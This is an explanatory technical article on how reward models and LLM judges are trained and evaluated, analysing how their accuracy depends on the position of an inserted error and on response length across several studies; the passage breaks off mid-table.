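# How reward-model accuracy depends on where an error lies and how long the response is

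## What reward models do and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses, as a stand-in for human preference or for a check of correctness. Developers use these scores to train the language model, called the policy in this context, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the reward model has learned from people's choices between responses, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A long response may contain only one wrong sentence, but most reward models give the whole response a single score or rank. Whether the error lowers that score or rank may depend on how far into the response it appears and how much other text surrounds it.

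Language models now write reports, stories and step-by-step reasoning that run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve them. Older benchmarks for reward models used responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, as Huang, He and colleagues point out in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026). Good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence about long responses, because errors are distributed differently in them. A 20-token false statement makes up a tenth of a 200-token answer but only 0.4% of a 5,000-token report, and the short answer's beginning and end are only a few sentences apart. If a reward model misses errors in some part of a long response, training won't discourage the policy from making them there.

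### Learning from pairs of responses

Reward-model training starts with a person comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one, sometimes with a grade for how much better it is. A language model or an automatic check can take the person's place. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of the chosen response and the rejected one. Some projects collect longer rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

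The developer then takes a copy of a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The rule for this adjustment goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the form that developers use by writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score. The probability then depends only on the difference between the scores:

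P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Suppose the chosen response gets 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss is 0.18 in magnitude for the correctly ranked pair and 0.82 for the wrongly ranked one, so training pushes the wrongly ranked pair's scores about four and a half times as hard.

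Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the same model's scores for other responses to the prompt. The label applies to the response as a whole. A pair that differs only in one false date on the ninth page gets the same one-bit label as a pair that differs in every sentence. The loss does not indicate where the error is, so the model can learn which passages matter only from patterns across many pairs.

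*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for a trained reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization updates the policy's parameters based on the score. Rejection sampling draws many answers, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains a model further on them. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to one prompt and the user receives the highest-scoring one, with no change to the policy's parameters.

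### Three types of reward model

The model just described is a sequence classifier, which papers also call a discriminative or scalar reward model. It reads a prompt and one response as a single sequence and outputs one number. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) explains that the language model turns every token into a vector, and the new layer multiplies the last token's vector by a row of learned weights to produce the score. The model reads each response separately, so a response gets the same score regardless of which response it is compared with.

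A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write. It takes judging instructions, the prompt and one or more responses as input, and it outputs text from which a program extracts a score or a choice. An ordinary chat model can do this without further training, though developers also fine-tune models to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the practice under the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Its standard prompt instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with generative judges, treats sequence classifiers and generative judges as the two mainstream designs.

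Process reward models score each step of a solution rather than the solution as a whole. They are used mostly for mathematics and other reasoning, where solutions divide naturally into steps. In the common version, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the model takes the prompt and the solution up to step *t* and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for that step. Later steps are not part of the input, so a contradiction in step 9 cannot affect the score for step 3. Training requires a label for every step. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) lists human annotators, other models, and Monte Carlo simulation as sources of these labels. The simulation usually completes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct. Human and simulated labels can disagree. As Lambert notes, a human label records whether the step is correct, which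 need not match whether the solution is on the right path. A simulated label comes closer to measuring whether the solution is on the right path.

Some designs fall between these types. Outcome reward models output a probability at every token that the final answer will be correct, which resembles step-by-step scoring. But developers train them by copying one label, right or wrong, onto every token of the solution, so the training data don't mark where the reasoning failed. Generative process reward models write out their assessment of each step. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) examines a recent addition, the typed decision model. It can read two responses together, as a generative judge does, but returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing any text.

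### Scoring and selection

A generative judge can work in two modes. In scoring mode, it reads one response at a time and grades it, for example from 1 to 10, and the developer compares the grades afterwards. In selection mode, it reads all the candidate responses together and picks the best. Zheng and colleagues call these modes single answer grading and pairwise comparison, while Malik and colleagues call them ratings and rankings. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides reward models into pointwise and pairwise, which is nearly the same distinction.

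In selection mode, the judge compares responses directly, so it can detect a small difference that separate grades would miss. However, this requires a longer input. Four responses of 3,000 tokens each make an input of more than 12,000 tokens, while scoring mode would use four separate inputs of a little over 3,000. Scoring keeps each input shorter but produces ties, because a judge choosing from ten grades will often give several responses the same one.

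How a benchmark counts ties can change its results a great deal. Malik and colleagues split one point among the responses tied for the top grade, so a correct response earns half a point if it ties with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. Huang and colleagues count any tie between the chosen response and a rejected one as a failure. A judge that gave every response a 7 would therefore score 25% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Sequence classifiers rarely produce ties because their scores are decimal numbers.

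### Accuracy and its chance levels

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing would get 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, uses this measure. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with a verifiable reason for the preference where possible, such as a bug in the code or an incorrect fact.

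Best-of-n accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model scores the chosen response above all n − 1 rejected ones. Random guessing would be right 1/n of the time, or 25% for the sets of four that *RewardBench 2* mostly uses. A lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which helps on hard material where many reward models would score near 50% on pairs.

The same percentage therefore means different things on the two measures. A score of 70% is 20 points above chance on pairs and 45 points above chance on a four-way choice. If a reward model gets 70% on four-way choices, and each choice is split into three pairs of the chosen response against a rejected one, the chosen response wins all three pairs in 70% of cases and at most two in the rest. Its pairwise accuracy must then lie between 70% and 90%. Conversely, a reward model with 70% pairwise accuracy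 could have a four-way accuracy anywhere from 10% to 70%, and the figure is higher when its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, can give a single estimate inside those ranges. In this model, the probability of picking an item first is its strength divided by the sum of all the items' strengths. If the chosen response is *w* times as strong as each of three rivals, it beats any one of them with probability w/(w + 1) and wins the four-way choice with probability w/(w + 3).

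| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy on this model |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 87.5% | 70% |
| 95% | 86% |

Under this model, 70% accuracy on a best-of-4 choice corresponds to 87.5% on pairs. The conversion is rough because real prompts differ in difficulty and rejected responses are not equally weak, but the gap is large enough that comparing pairwise and best-of-4 figures without adjustment would be misleading.

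### Four distinctions

Error position is how far into a response an error lies, as a fraction of the response's length. In a 4,000-token report, a wrong date at token 400 has an error position of 0.1, and the same wrong date at token 3,600 has an error position of 0.9. The measure applies to every type of reward model.

Much of the literature uses "position bias" to mean the candidate order effect, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. Lukassen and colleagues illustrate it with two one-line answers, "3.8 > 3.11" and "3.11 > 3.8", shown in one order and then the other. A judge that picks the first answer both times has given contradictory verdicts, and the answers are too short for this to depend on where in a response an error lies. The usual check is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues propose declaring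 a winner only if the same response wins both times, and a tie otherwise. A sequence classifier doesn't need this check because it processes each response separately.

For a judge in selection mode, the two effects can be hard to separate. Suppose the judge reads two 3,000-token responses one after the other. An error in the last sentence of the first response has an error position close to 1 but is near the middle of the judge's whole input. If the judge misses the error, the cause could be the error's position in the response, its position in the whole input, or a general bias towards the first response. Swapping the two responses moves the error to the end of the input without changing its position in the response, which helps distinguish these explanations.

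Response length is also easily confused with context length. Response length is the number of tokens in the response being judged, while context length counts everything the reward model reads, including the prompt and any source documents. A 150-token summary of a 20,000-token court ruling is a short response in a long context, while a 6,000-token story written from a one-line prompt is a long response in a context only slightly longer than the story. A reward model could succeed at finding the passage in the ruling needed to check the summary, yet fail to keep track of the story.

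Length preference, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher whatever their quality. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the wrong answer wins because it is wordier: "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8". Length preference is different from a loss of accuracy as responses grow longer. A sequence classifier whose score is the true quality of a response plus one point for every 1,000 tokens would rank a poor response of 3,000 tokens (quality 1, score 4) above a good one of 1,000 (quality 2, score 3). But the bonus cancels out between responses of equal length, so the classifier would rank such pairs correctly at both 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. A reward model that loses accuracy with length might instead rank nine in ten equal-length pairs correctly at 1,000 tokens and only six in ten at 8,000, without favouring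 longer responses.

Researchers can separate the two by controlling length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) keep every summary to about a tenth of its article's length before asking judges to compare them, so a preference for length has little effect. Without such a control, a benchmark can give higher scores to models with this bias. If its chosen responses are usually longer than its rejected ones, a reward model that simply picked the longer response would get a high accuracy, and might appear to handle long responses well without detecting any errors.

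## Planting one error at different depths in a long response

A matched insertion test removes the influence of length by comparing two copies of the same response. The tester inserts a flawed passage into one copy and a similar but sound passage at the same place in the other, then repeats this at other depths. Huang and colleagues' Long-form Needle-in-a-Haystack Test, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, applies this method to reward models using responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. In this test, a sequence classifier was more accurate on errors near the end of a response, and its accuracy changed relatively little with length. GPT-4o, used as a generative judge, was least accurate on errors in the middle and lost accuracy as responses grew.

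This is the most direct evidence on error position in ordinary prose. But it comes from only two models, and how to interpret GPT-4o's results depends on a detail of the procedure that the paper doesn't specify.

### Where the method comes from

Needle-in-a-haystack tests originally measured retrieval. In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt released *Needle In A Haystack* (gkamradt, 2023), a program that hides one fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and checks whether a language model can retrieve it. His spreadsheet, *LLM Context Length Testing*, charts GPT-4's performance by the length of the text and the fact's depth within it.

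Machlab (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, ran the procedure on nine models. Each prompt contained an instruction to use only the information provided, a stretch of Paul Graham's essays with one extra sentence inserted, and a question about that sentence. Depth ran from 0% at the start of the essays to 100% at the end. The study tested eight of the models at 35 lengths and 35 depths, or 1,225 combinations, and tested GPT-4 Turbo at 25 lengths and 25 depths to save money. GPT-4 Turbo graded every answer from 1 to 5, and a heatmap showed the grades by length and depth.

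The choice of needle made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% when the needle was a sentence about a company called PistachioAI receiving a patent. It scored 68% when the needle was a claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and 94% when the same sentence named an invented town and park. With the San Francisco needle, the model sometimes ignored the text and recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Machlab concludes that a single needle is not enough to measure a model's recall.

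Judging a response differs from a retrieval test, where the question specifies what to look for. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *NOLIMA* that the question and the needle (the sentence to be found) often share words, so a model can find the needle by literal matching. The question "What did PistachioAI receive before its Series A?" repeats most of its needle. A reward model gets no such question and has to notice a false sentence without knowing that there is one.

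*Needle-in-the-Haystack* (Schuster, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) partly did this, and Huang and colleagues name it as an inspiration. The models it tested had to decide whether a product description violated a cease-and-desist declaration, a company's legal undertaking to stop some practice. This requires understanding both texts, though the model still learns from the declaration what kind of violation to look for.

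### Building the pairs

Huang and colleagues randomly drew 100 instructions from their main benchmark's tasks in question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat and writing. They left out mathematical reasoning because an inserted error would disrupt the logic of a solution. For each instruction, Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers extended any that were too short.

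The researchers inserted two kinds of passages, which the paper calls dimensions. For Factuality, GPT-4o wrote a false statement to fit the text around the insertion point. For Safety, they used ready-made harmful phrases based on common problems listed in an earlier safety benchmark. In both cases, the other copy received a similar passage that was true or harmless.

Suppose the response is a 4,000-token history of the Suez Canal. One copy gets the sentence "The canal opened to shipping in 1869" and the other gets "The canal opened to shipping in 1896" at the same point. Both copies get a sentence because, if only the flawed one did, a reward model could prefer the other for being shorter or reading more smoothly. The copies also share their topic, style and any mistakes Gemini made. A reward model that ranks such pairs correctly far more often than chance must be responding to the inserted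 passage.

The matching is weaker between pairs than within them. At a given length, the same response can be reused with the error at each depth, so the surrounding text stays the same. But Gemini wrote a separate response for each length. An 8,000-token response may be more repetitive than a 1,000-token one, or cover more obscure material, and either could affect accuracy. The test therefore measures the effect of position better than the effect of length.

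The difficulty of Factuality errors may also vary with depth, because GPT-4o fitted each one to the surrounding text. A false statement in an introduction might contradict something widely known, while one in the middle might change a minor detail. If so, errors in the middle would be harder to detect for reasons other than their position. The Safety phrases mostly avoid this problem because their content doesn't depend on the surrounding text. However, a ready-made harmful phrase probably stands out more than harmful advice that a model has worked into its answer.

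GPT-4o also wrote the false statements and was one of the judges. A model can presumably recognise the falsehoods it writes, so this overlap may have raised GPT-4o's accuracy relative to the classifier's. The overlap is less likely to have affected the comparison between depths.

### One error per pair

The number of insertions grows with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. This could mean that an 8,000-token response contains eight errors at once, or that it is the basis for eight pairs with one error each. The total number of pairs points to the second reading. If each response contained all its errors at once, 100 instructions at eight lengths would make 800 pairs per dimension and 1,600 in all. With one error per pair, the count is:

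100 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8) = 3,600 pairs per dimension, or 7,200 over both

Huang and colleagues report 7,200 pairs, so each pair almost certainly contains one error. They also could not have plotted accuracy against the position of a single error if each response had contained several.

Under this design, most of the pairs involve long responses:

| Response length | Insertion points | Pairs per dimension | Share of pairs |
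| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1K tokens | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 2K | 2 | 200 | 6% |
| 4K | 4 | 400 | 11% |
| 6K | 6 | 600 | 17% |
| 8K | 8 | 800 | 22% |

The four longest lengths, 5K to 8K, account for 72% of the pairs, so an average over the whole test would mostly reflect those lengths. Short responses provide little information about the effect of position, because a 1K response has only one insertion point and 3K is the shortest length with separate points for the beginning, middle and end.

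If each cell of a heatmap represents one insertion point at one length, it holds about 100 pairs. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. At 80% accuracy this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±8 points. Even if the true accuracy were 80% everywhere, the highest and lowest of 36 independent cells would typically differ by about 17 points. A trend across many cells is therefore stronger evidence of a real effect than one low cell, which could easily be due to chance. The 800 pairs at 8K tokens would have a standard error of only 1.4 points if they were independent, but they come from 100 responses, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

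The cells could be even smaller, because Huang and colleagues describe the placement as random as well as uniform. If they drew depths at random and sorted them into eight bands, each cell for 1K responses would hold about 12 pairs, with a standard error of 11 points.

### Results for the two models

The classifier was Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the generative judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper presents their accuracy in four heatmaps, one for each model on each dimension.

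GPT-4o was relatively accurate on responses of 1K to 2K tokens and generally became less accurate as they grew longer. It was more accurate when the error was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. Huang and colleagues link this to the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. The classifier's accuracy varied less with length but depended strongly on the error's position, and was higher for errors towards the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this position effect comes from the classifier's training data, in which the two responses of a pair may differ mostly in their later parts.

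The written results describe one pattern per model and don't separate Factuality from Safety. They mention "significant" and "strong" correlations but give no coefficients. A single coefficient would have been a poor summary for GPT-4o, because accuracy that dips symmetrically in the middle has zero linear correlation with depth.

It is hard to know how much the effect matters without figures for its size. A reward model that was right on 95% of late errors and 90% of early ones would have only a mild weakness. One that was right on 90% of late errors and 60% of early ones would miss most early errors, because pairwise accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model detects a share d of errors and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2. A model with 90% accuracy therefore detects 80% of errors, and one with 60% accuracy detects only 20%.

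Huang and colleagues state their conclusions for classifiers and generative models in general, but they tested only one of each. The two models differ in developer, base model and training data, so the type of reward model may not explain the difference in their results. Both date from 2024, and they ranked 17th and last among the 22 top-performing models in the paper's main results. The test also stops at 8K tokens, while some responses in the main benchmark exceed 30,000.

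GPT-4o's decline with length is open to another explanation, because each length has a different set of insertion points. Suppose a judge's accuracy depends only on error position, and is 90% at either end of a response and 70% in the exact middle:

accuracy = 70 + 80 × (position − 0.5)²

The judge averages 90% accuracy when the error is planted at either the very beginning or the very end of a 2K response, and 79% when it is planted at one of eight evenly spaced points from the beginning to the end of an 8K response. Length has no effect on this judge, so the 11-point drop comes from the choice of insertion points, even though it looks like an effect of length.

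The decline disappears if each insertion point is in the middle of its own 1,000-token segment. The same judge then averages 75% at 2K and 77% at 8K. Comparing errors at the same depth across lengths would also avoid the problem, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether they based their statement about GPT-4o's decline on that comparison or on averages.

### Did GPT-4o grade each response or choose between two?

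Huang and colleagues do not state whether GPT-4o judged the pairs in scoring mode or selection mode. For the main benchmark, they report selection-mode results because scoring mode produced frequent ties, which they count as failures. GPT-4o's overall score on that benchmark was 41% in scoring mode and 61% in selection mode. Selection mode therefore seems more likely for the insertion test too, but the results would mean something different in scoring mode.

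In scoring mode, ties would be very common because the two copies are almost identical. If ties counted as failures, accuracy could fall well below 50%. Suppose GPT-4o detected every false sentence and lowered its score in proportion to how much of the response was false. One false sentence might reduce a 1,000-token answer's score from 8 to 7 out of 10, while an 8,000-token answer's score would still round to 8. GPT-4o's measured accuracy would then fall with length even though it detected every error. A classifier's decimal scores can reflect a much smaller deduction, so the classifier could look more robust to length simply because its scale is finer.

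In selection mode, an error's position in the prompt depends on which response comes first. If the two responses are equally long and we ignore the short instructions around them, an error a fraction p of the way through the flawed response is p/2 of the way through the prompt when that response comes first, and (1 + p)/2 when it comes second.

| Error position in the response | Position in the prompt, flawed response first | Position in the prompt, flawed response second |
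| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 (middle) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 1 (end) | 0.5 | 1 |

The "lost in the middle" effect should therefore be strongest for errors at the end of the first response or the start of the second. GPT-4o instead did worst on errors in the middle of a response, a quarter or three quarters of the way through the prompt.

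Suppose GPT-4o's accuracy depended only on the error's position in the prompt. As the error moved from the start of the flawed response to the end, accuracy would fall steadily if that response came first and rise steadily if it came second. Neither order alone would produce a dip in the middle of the response.

Averaging over both orders could produce a dip, depending on the shape of the curve. If the formula above applied to prompt position, average accuracy would be 80% for errors at either end of a response and 75% for errors in the middle, a dip of 5 points compared with 20 in the prompt as a whole. If accuracy instead fell in a straight line from 90% at each end of the prompt to 70% in the middle, the average would be 80% at every position in the response.

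If GPT-4o chose between two responses, its lower accuracy on errors in the middle could be an effect of the error's position in the response or a diluted effect of its position in the prompt. Separate results for each order of the two responses would distinguish these explanations, because only an effect of position in the response would produce a dip in both orders.

Selection also affects how to interpret GPT-4o's decline with length. Two 8K responses make a prompt of over 16,000 tokens, and *LongRM* (2025) finds that generative judges lose accuracy as the total context grows. The false passage and its sound counterpart are also always one full response apart, from 1,000 tokens in the shortest pairs to 8,000 in the longest. A judge that compares matching passages would have to connect text over a greater distance as responses grew, and it might do better with a single 8K response.

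The order of the two responses could also matter more than usual, because a judge that misses the planted error has almost nothing else to base its choice on. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first of two responses 60% of the time, while the paper's own judge initially favoured the second. Suppose a judge notices the error in half the pairs and otherwise picks the first response 60% of the time. It will be right 80% of the time when the copy without the error comes first and 70% when it comes second. Using each order equally often would give 75%.

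The classifier's results are easier to interpret. Its input is only the prompt and one response, so an error near the end of the response is also near the end of the input.

Other work also suggests that placement within a text can affect a reward model's score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied where the correct answer appeared in a list of options and found statistically significant position effects in every reward model tested, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. DeBERTa, an older model, strongly favoured the last option, while newer models had different position biases. But a list of answer options is much shorter and more regular than a long response with one false sentence.

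### Evidence from newer work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on reward models from 2025 or 2026. The closest parallel is *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* by He, Gu and colleagues (2026), which benchmarks error detection in financial documents. They used GPT-4o to insert errors into documents, most of them Chinese, and had experts check the results, which left 4,123 errors in 973 documents. The models tested had to extract each faulty sentence and name the type of error. They were best at finding errors near the end of a document, second best near the beginning, and worst in the middle.

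He et al. also found that the model's F1 score fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports.

Both findings resemble GPT-4o's results in the insertion test. Each model read one document at a time, so the findings suggest that models can be worse at catching errors in the middle even when the prompt doesn't contain two responses. The task was easier in one respect, because the models knew they were looking for errors, but they also had to locate and classify each error, which a reward model doesn't have to do.

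In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found a different pattern for harmful content. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. They were generally most reliable at the beginning of a list, although in longer lists they sometimes did about as well in the middle.

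This agrees with GPT-4o's decline with length but not with the classifier's advantage on late errors. The comparison with the Safety dimension is loose, because harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list and the remaining sentences were unrelated to one another. Ghorbanpour and Fraser chose unrelated sentences so that they could vary length and position independently, but the resulting lists do not resemble coherent responses.

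Newer models have also shown position effects in retrieval. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) asked six models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to locate quotations in a 120,000-token transcript of the US Congress. In the more accurate of the two main text formats, they averaged 88% accuracy for quotations in the first third and 79% for those in the last third. The weakness in the last third was greater for small models, and when the quotation came after the transcript in the prompt instead of before it.

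In a separate run over ten transcripts, however, accuracy was 99% in the first third, 95% in the middle and 97% in the last. McCammon concludes that position effects varied with the set-up. A strong position effect in one long-context test is therefore weak evidence that the same model would show one when acting as a judge.

Other researchers have tested newer judges by inserting errors, but without varying the depth. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), one experiment changed a number between 40% and 70% of the way through a mathematical solution, so that a judge couldn't find the error by checking only the first or last step. Three judges assessed the same 720 solutions with and without the change. The analysis used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions by counting the items whose results differ between them.

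The same method would suit the insertion test. A response provides evidence of a position effect only if the reward model is right with the error at one depth, such as 10%, and wrong with it at another, such as 50%. Counting these responses would measure the effect more precisely than comparing two heatmap cells as if they came from unrelated responses.

The pattern may differ again for reasoning, which Huang and colleagues left out. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that false statements changed judges' verdicts more when placed before a chain of reasoning than after it.

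## Inserting false statements into reasoning and documents

False statements have a greater effect when they are placed before a chain of reasoning, but true statements in the same places have a similar effect. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the interruption itself rather than from judges detecting early errors better.

The experiments in this section test generative judges, or general language models that look for errors in a single text. None tests a sequence classifier.

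### Irrelevant statements before and after the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi used 500 factual questions that the open model Qwen3-8B had answered with written reasoning, getting 44.8% right. They showed each judge the question, the reasoning and the answer, and told it to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The pass rate is the share of answers that the judge marked "certain".

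They then inserted a block of four common-knowledge statements, unrelated to the question, at the start or end of the reasoning. The statements covered the Earth's 365-day orbit of the Sun, the freezing point of water, the number of bones in the human skeleton, and the largest ocean. In other versions, they made one or all of the statements false, for example by changing the length of the Earth's orbit to 100 days.

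| Judge | No insertion | True, start | True, end | All false, start | All false, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

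Inserting true statements at the start lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 91.0% to 61.0%, while inserting them at the end lowered it only to 86.0%. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the statements at the start and to 39.2% with them at the end. All six judges had a lower pass rate with the statements at the start than at the end, although the difference was only 0.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

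For the three Qwen3 judges, an interruption at the start of the reasoning removed the whole effect of seeing it. When they saw no reasoning, Qwen3-8B passed 63.0% of answers, Qwen3-14B 62.8% and Qwen3-32B 79.4%. These rates are 2 to 5 percentage points higher than when the reasoning opened with four true but irrelevant statements.

Tu, Ni and Bi compare this to how people read, where an error at the beginning discredits the whole chain of reasoning but one at the end leaves the earlier steps intact. Their example is Qwen3-8B's 61.0% and 86.0%, from a condition where they call the inserted content counterfactual. But the inserted statements are true, so the example can't show how the judge responds to errors. A simpler explanation is that reasoning looks broken from the start if it opens with facts about the Earth's orbit, whereas facts inserted at the end come after it has reached an answer.

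### Separating falsity from interruption

The true statements serve as a control. The extra drop due to falsity is the pass rate with true statements minus the pass rate with false statements at the same position. A negative number means the judge passed more answers when the statements were false.

| Judge | Drop from true statements, start | Drop from true statements, end | Extra drop if all false, start | Extra drop if all false, end |
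| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 5.0 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2 | −3.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.4 | 1.8 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 9.4 | −5.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 22.6 | 1.0 | −8.2 |

The extra drop from false statements doesn't depend consistently on their position. It was larger at the start for Qwen3-8B and larger at the end for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o passed more answers when the statements at the start were false than when they were true. Averaged over the six judges, the extra drop was 2.5 points at the start and 4.2 at the end. Early interruptions matter more, but these results don't show that judges detect early falsehoods better.

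Many of these differences could also be due to chance. A pass rate near 50% over 500 answers has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and comparing the extra drops at two positions involves four such rates. Qwen3-14B's 9-point difference between start and end is only about twice its standard error if the four rates are independent, though the real uncertainty is probably smaller because the rates come from the same answers. We can learn little about falsity at the start from DeepSeek-V3.1, because a pass rate of 1.0% can hardly fall further.

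GPT-4o's result at the start is odd in another way. Its pass rate fell from 18.4% with no false statements to 13.4% with one, 8.6% with two and 7.8% with three, then rose to 23.4% when all were supposedly false. The inserted texts, printed in the paper's appendix, may explain part of this. The version labelled as having three errors contains four, and the one labelled "all" contains three, because it still correctly describes the Pacific as the largest ocean. If the researchers used the texts as printed, GPT-4o's pass rate with all four statements false was 7.8%, and the extra drop at the start was 10.6 points instead of −5.0. There is no matching figure for the end.

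The version with one false statement avoids this problem. The extra drop was 2.2 points at the start and 3.8 at the end for Qwen3-8B, and 5.0 and 3.4 for GPT-4o. The two positions did not differ by more than 2 points for any judge.

Pass rate also differs from accuracy. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, a perfect judge would pass 44.8% of them whatever irrelevant text surrounded the reasoning. Qwen3-8B passed 91.0%, so it must have passed at least 84% of the wrong answers, and a lower pass rate could have been an improvement. GPT-4o passed 18.4%, so it rejected at least 59% of the correct answers. A judge may also reply "uncertain" to express doubt about the answer without having found any error.

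The judges also had to give their verdicts immediately, because reasoning first would have taken too much computation. A judge that reasoned first might identify a sentence about the Earth's orbit as irrelevant to the answer.

### A wrong number in the middle of a solution

Judges can miss errors even when they reason first. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, by Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, audits CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability. The older measure, Pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the correct answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge to approve the attempt's chain of thought (CoT), so that lucky guesses don't count.

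The audit started from 720 correct solutions to problems from mathematics competitions and school exams, in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Each solution appeared in five variants:

- the original
- a wrong number 40% to 70% of the way through, with the final answer still correct
- the last quarter of the reasoning deleted, with the correct answer added back
- a wrong final answer after unchanged reasoning
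- a consistent wrong answer, which replaces the correct value everywhere in the reasoning as well

Each judge assessed every variant three times, and a solution passed if approvals outnumbered rejections. The table gives the share of solutions that did not pass.

| Variant | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
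| Last quarter deleted | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Wrong final answer | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

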